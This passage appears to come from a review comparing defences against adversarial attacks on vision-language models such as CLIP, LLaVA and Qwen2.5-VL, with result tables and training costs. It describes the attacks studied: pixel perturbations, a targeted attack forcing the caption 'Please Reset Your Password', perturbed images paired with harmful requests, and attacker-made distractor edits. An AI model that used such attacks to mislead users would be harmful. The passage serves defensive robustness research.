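TRAG also held up when the attack changed the text as well as the image. Cui and colleagues trained it on image-caption pairs, attacking only the images, and then tested it with attacks that altered the image and replaced one word of each caption. Averaged over the top one and top ten results, it found the right caption 61.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for TGA-ZSR. The comparison did not include AGH-MAT, the attention-based defence built for attacks on both image and text.

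### Training the language side on attacked images

In a large vision-language model, a language model processes the image features, so researchers can also intervene there. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) kept LLaVA's image encoder frozen and trained the language model and the projection, the layer that converts image features into the language model's format, on attacked images. They perturbed each training image with a three-step PGD attack, using a budget of 4/255, to make the correct response less likely.

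The frozen encoder was already robust because other researchers had pre-trained it from the start on attacked images and their captions, at web scale. It is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder. The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. The attack combines several runs of AutoAttack's adaptive PGD at 8/255.

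| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, language side trained on attacks | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE, ordinary training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust encoder, ordinary training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, language side trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

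Most of the improvement over FARE comes from the encoder, which adds 28.6 CIDEr points and 11.7 points of accuracy under attack. Training the language side adds another 1.9 and 4.3 points but lowers scores on clean inputs by 4.0 and 2.5 points. The captioning gain is small enough to question, and most of it comes from one of the two datasets. The question-answering gain is more convincing, with about five extra points on three of the four datasets.

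With ordinary CLIP, the same training made the model worse on clean images and gave no protection. The language model apparently can't recover information that the encoder has lost. Malik and colleagues found that, with CLIP, the projected features of clean and attacked images had a cosine similarity of only 0.53, compared with about 0.95 in their final model.

They also tried updating the robust encoder during the attacks on LLaVA. Clean performance rose slightly, but the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. This short training seems to have undone some of the robustness from the much larger pre-training, so they recommend freezing the encoder.

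Robust features don't help if the language model also receives fragile ones. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and ordinary CLIP, its COCO captioning score under a single adaptive PGD attack was 10.9, compared with 75.6 with the robust encoder alone. The combined model was trained only on clean images, so nothing in its training favored the robust features. Training on attacked images or adding an attention loss might teach it to rely on them, but Malik and colleagues tested neither with two encoders.

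The final model also resisted other attacks. Its scores under the Carlini-Wagner attack were similar to those under adaptive PGD. In another test, the attacker had 10,000 steps to make the model produce a chosen caption, such as "Please Reset Your Password". This succeeded almost every time with ordinary CLIP and usually with FARE at 8/255, but rarely with the robust encoder. Against perturbations made on other vision models, the robust encoder kept 10 to 12 points more accuracy than the closest rival, though this test used only 100 images. Perturbed images paired with harmful requests also produced less toxic text at every budget tested.

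All of these attacks use small pixel perturbations, so they don't show how the model would respond to a command written in plain letters. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, the final model had an F1 score of 84.8 (F1 combines missed objects and false alarms). The score was 83.4 before the language side was trained on attacks, 77.1 for FARE and 86.4 for ordinary CLIP.

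### An opponent that adds distractors

Handling distracting objects requires a different kind of training example. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set two models against each other, a method they call Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT). The attacker, an image-editing model, changes a picture to make the defender answer a question about it wrongly. The defender, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learns to answer correctly despite these changes.

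The attacker, an image editor, first needs training examples, because without them it gets the task wrong. When told to distract from a question about where a bicycle is, the untrained editor added a bicycle. To create the examples, a 72-billion-parameter model proposes an object and a place for it away from the objects in the question, and an image generator adds it to the picture. Bao and colleagues keep the picture only if it fools the original defender.

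Reinforcement learning then improves the attacker. An edit gets a reward of 0 if it changes any object in the question too much, 0.2 if it passes this check but the defender still answers correctly, and 1 if it passes and the defender fails twice. The check compares the area inside each object's box before and after the edit, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical areas. Each object needs a score of only 0.3, so fairly large changes to the objects can pass, and some training answers may no longer be correct for the edited images.

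The defender trains on edited pictures for which it answers correctly three to seven times out of ten. It receives a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for the right format. The attacker then trains against the improved defender, for three rounds in all. The attacker's first examples only added objects, but it also learned to remove them, change their colour and make nearly invisible pixel changes.

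HRBench, in the next table, asks about details in very large photographs.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 64.1% | 64.9% | 77.1 |
| Same method, unedited pictures | 74.8% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 79.8 |
| Fixed set of added distractions | 76.1% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 78.2 |
| AOT, one round | 75.6% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 80.1 |
| AOT, three rounds | 80.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 80.0 |

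AOT scores 6.6 to 9.2 points higher than the untrained model on the three image benchmarks. On HRBench, reinforcement learning on unedited pictures alone gives most of the gain, and the attacker adds less than a point. On V*, the attacker adds 5.5 points, or 13 more correct answers out of 238.

Training on the edited pictures also helped models that had not been paired with the attacker. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 86.6%, compared with 81.9% after training on unedited pictures, and Gemma 3 27B reached 55.9%, compared with 53.8%. After two rounds, a defender trained only on the hardest edits scored 73.1% on V*, four points below one trained on edits of intermediate difficulty.

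AOT penalises reliance on a distractor whatever path the information takes through the network. If the distractor influences the answer through the evidence's own token, an attention loss may miss it, but the answer will still be wrong and the defender will get no reward. However, the defender trains only on distractions that its attacker can generate. Bao and colleagues also don't report how often a newly trained attacker fools the final defender, which would be the most direct test of robustness to distracting content.

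### What the training costs

Cui and colleagues timed the CLIP methods on ImageNet with the same two graphics cards. The memory figures are per card.

| Method | Minutes per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 24.5 | 10 | 4.1 | 4.8 GiB |
| FARE | 90.6 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.0 GiB |
| AGFT | 27.4 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 GiB |
| PMG-AFT | 36.9 | 10 | 6.2 | 8.0 GiB |
| TRAG | 49.3 | 5 | 4.1 | 7.3 GiB |
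| TGA-ZSR | 44.6 | 10 | 7.4 | 8.2 GiB |

TGA-ZSR uses the most memory and takes the longest to train. It takes longer than TRAG because it trains for twice as many epochs, although each epoch is slightly shorter. TRAG also needs about six minutes before training to calculate its directions. None of these methods requires boxes or human attention maps, and FARE doesn't need class labels either.

For large vision-language models, the attention loss may take fewer resources than the alternatives. EASE needs boxes, but they cost only about $48 in all, and Hu and colleagues save memory by applying the loss to a sample of each response's tokens. AOT also needs boxes, to check the attacker's edits. In addition, it has to train an image editor that takes 40 steps to produce each picture, then run the defender ten times on every candidate. Bao and colleagues give no training times. Training LLaVA's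 language side on three-step attacks adds three forward and backward passes to each update, so it should take roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. The robust encoder also needs web-scale pre-training, although anyone can now download the trained encoder.

### Where a direct comparison is missing

In their re-test on CLIP, Cui and colleagues compared an attention loss directly with feature and prediction matching, and the attention loss did worse than the best of the matching methods. In a direct comparison on robots, however, SARF, which adds an attention loss, withstood a patch that almost always defeated a defence based on matching overall features.

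Malik and colleagues did not include an attention loss in their comparison. FARE is the only method tested both there and in the study that tested TGA-ZSR in LLaVA, where FARE did much better than TGA-ZSR. This suggests that the robust encoder has a large advantage, but the two studies used different attack budgets and image sizes.

EASE and AOT haven't met in the same test either. Their raw scores are not comparable, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts at 78.5% on V* in one study and 71.0% in the other, and the scores imply that EASE's version of V* has 191 questions instead of 238. But both studies include a model trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary pictures with no attention loss, so their gains over that model can at least be set side by side:

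| Gain in points | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| AOT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| EASE, Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| AOT, Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | Not reported |

The gains are similar in size, even though one method trains the model where to look and the other only rewards correct answers. The training pictures differ, so small differences between the rows are weak evidence that one method is better. A fairer test would train both methods on AOT's pictures, which already have boxes around the objects in each question. Adding EASE's loss to AOT's defender and testing the result against a new attacker would show whether an attention target still helps a model that has already trained on distractors.
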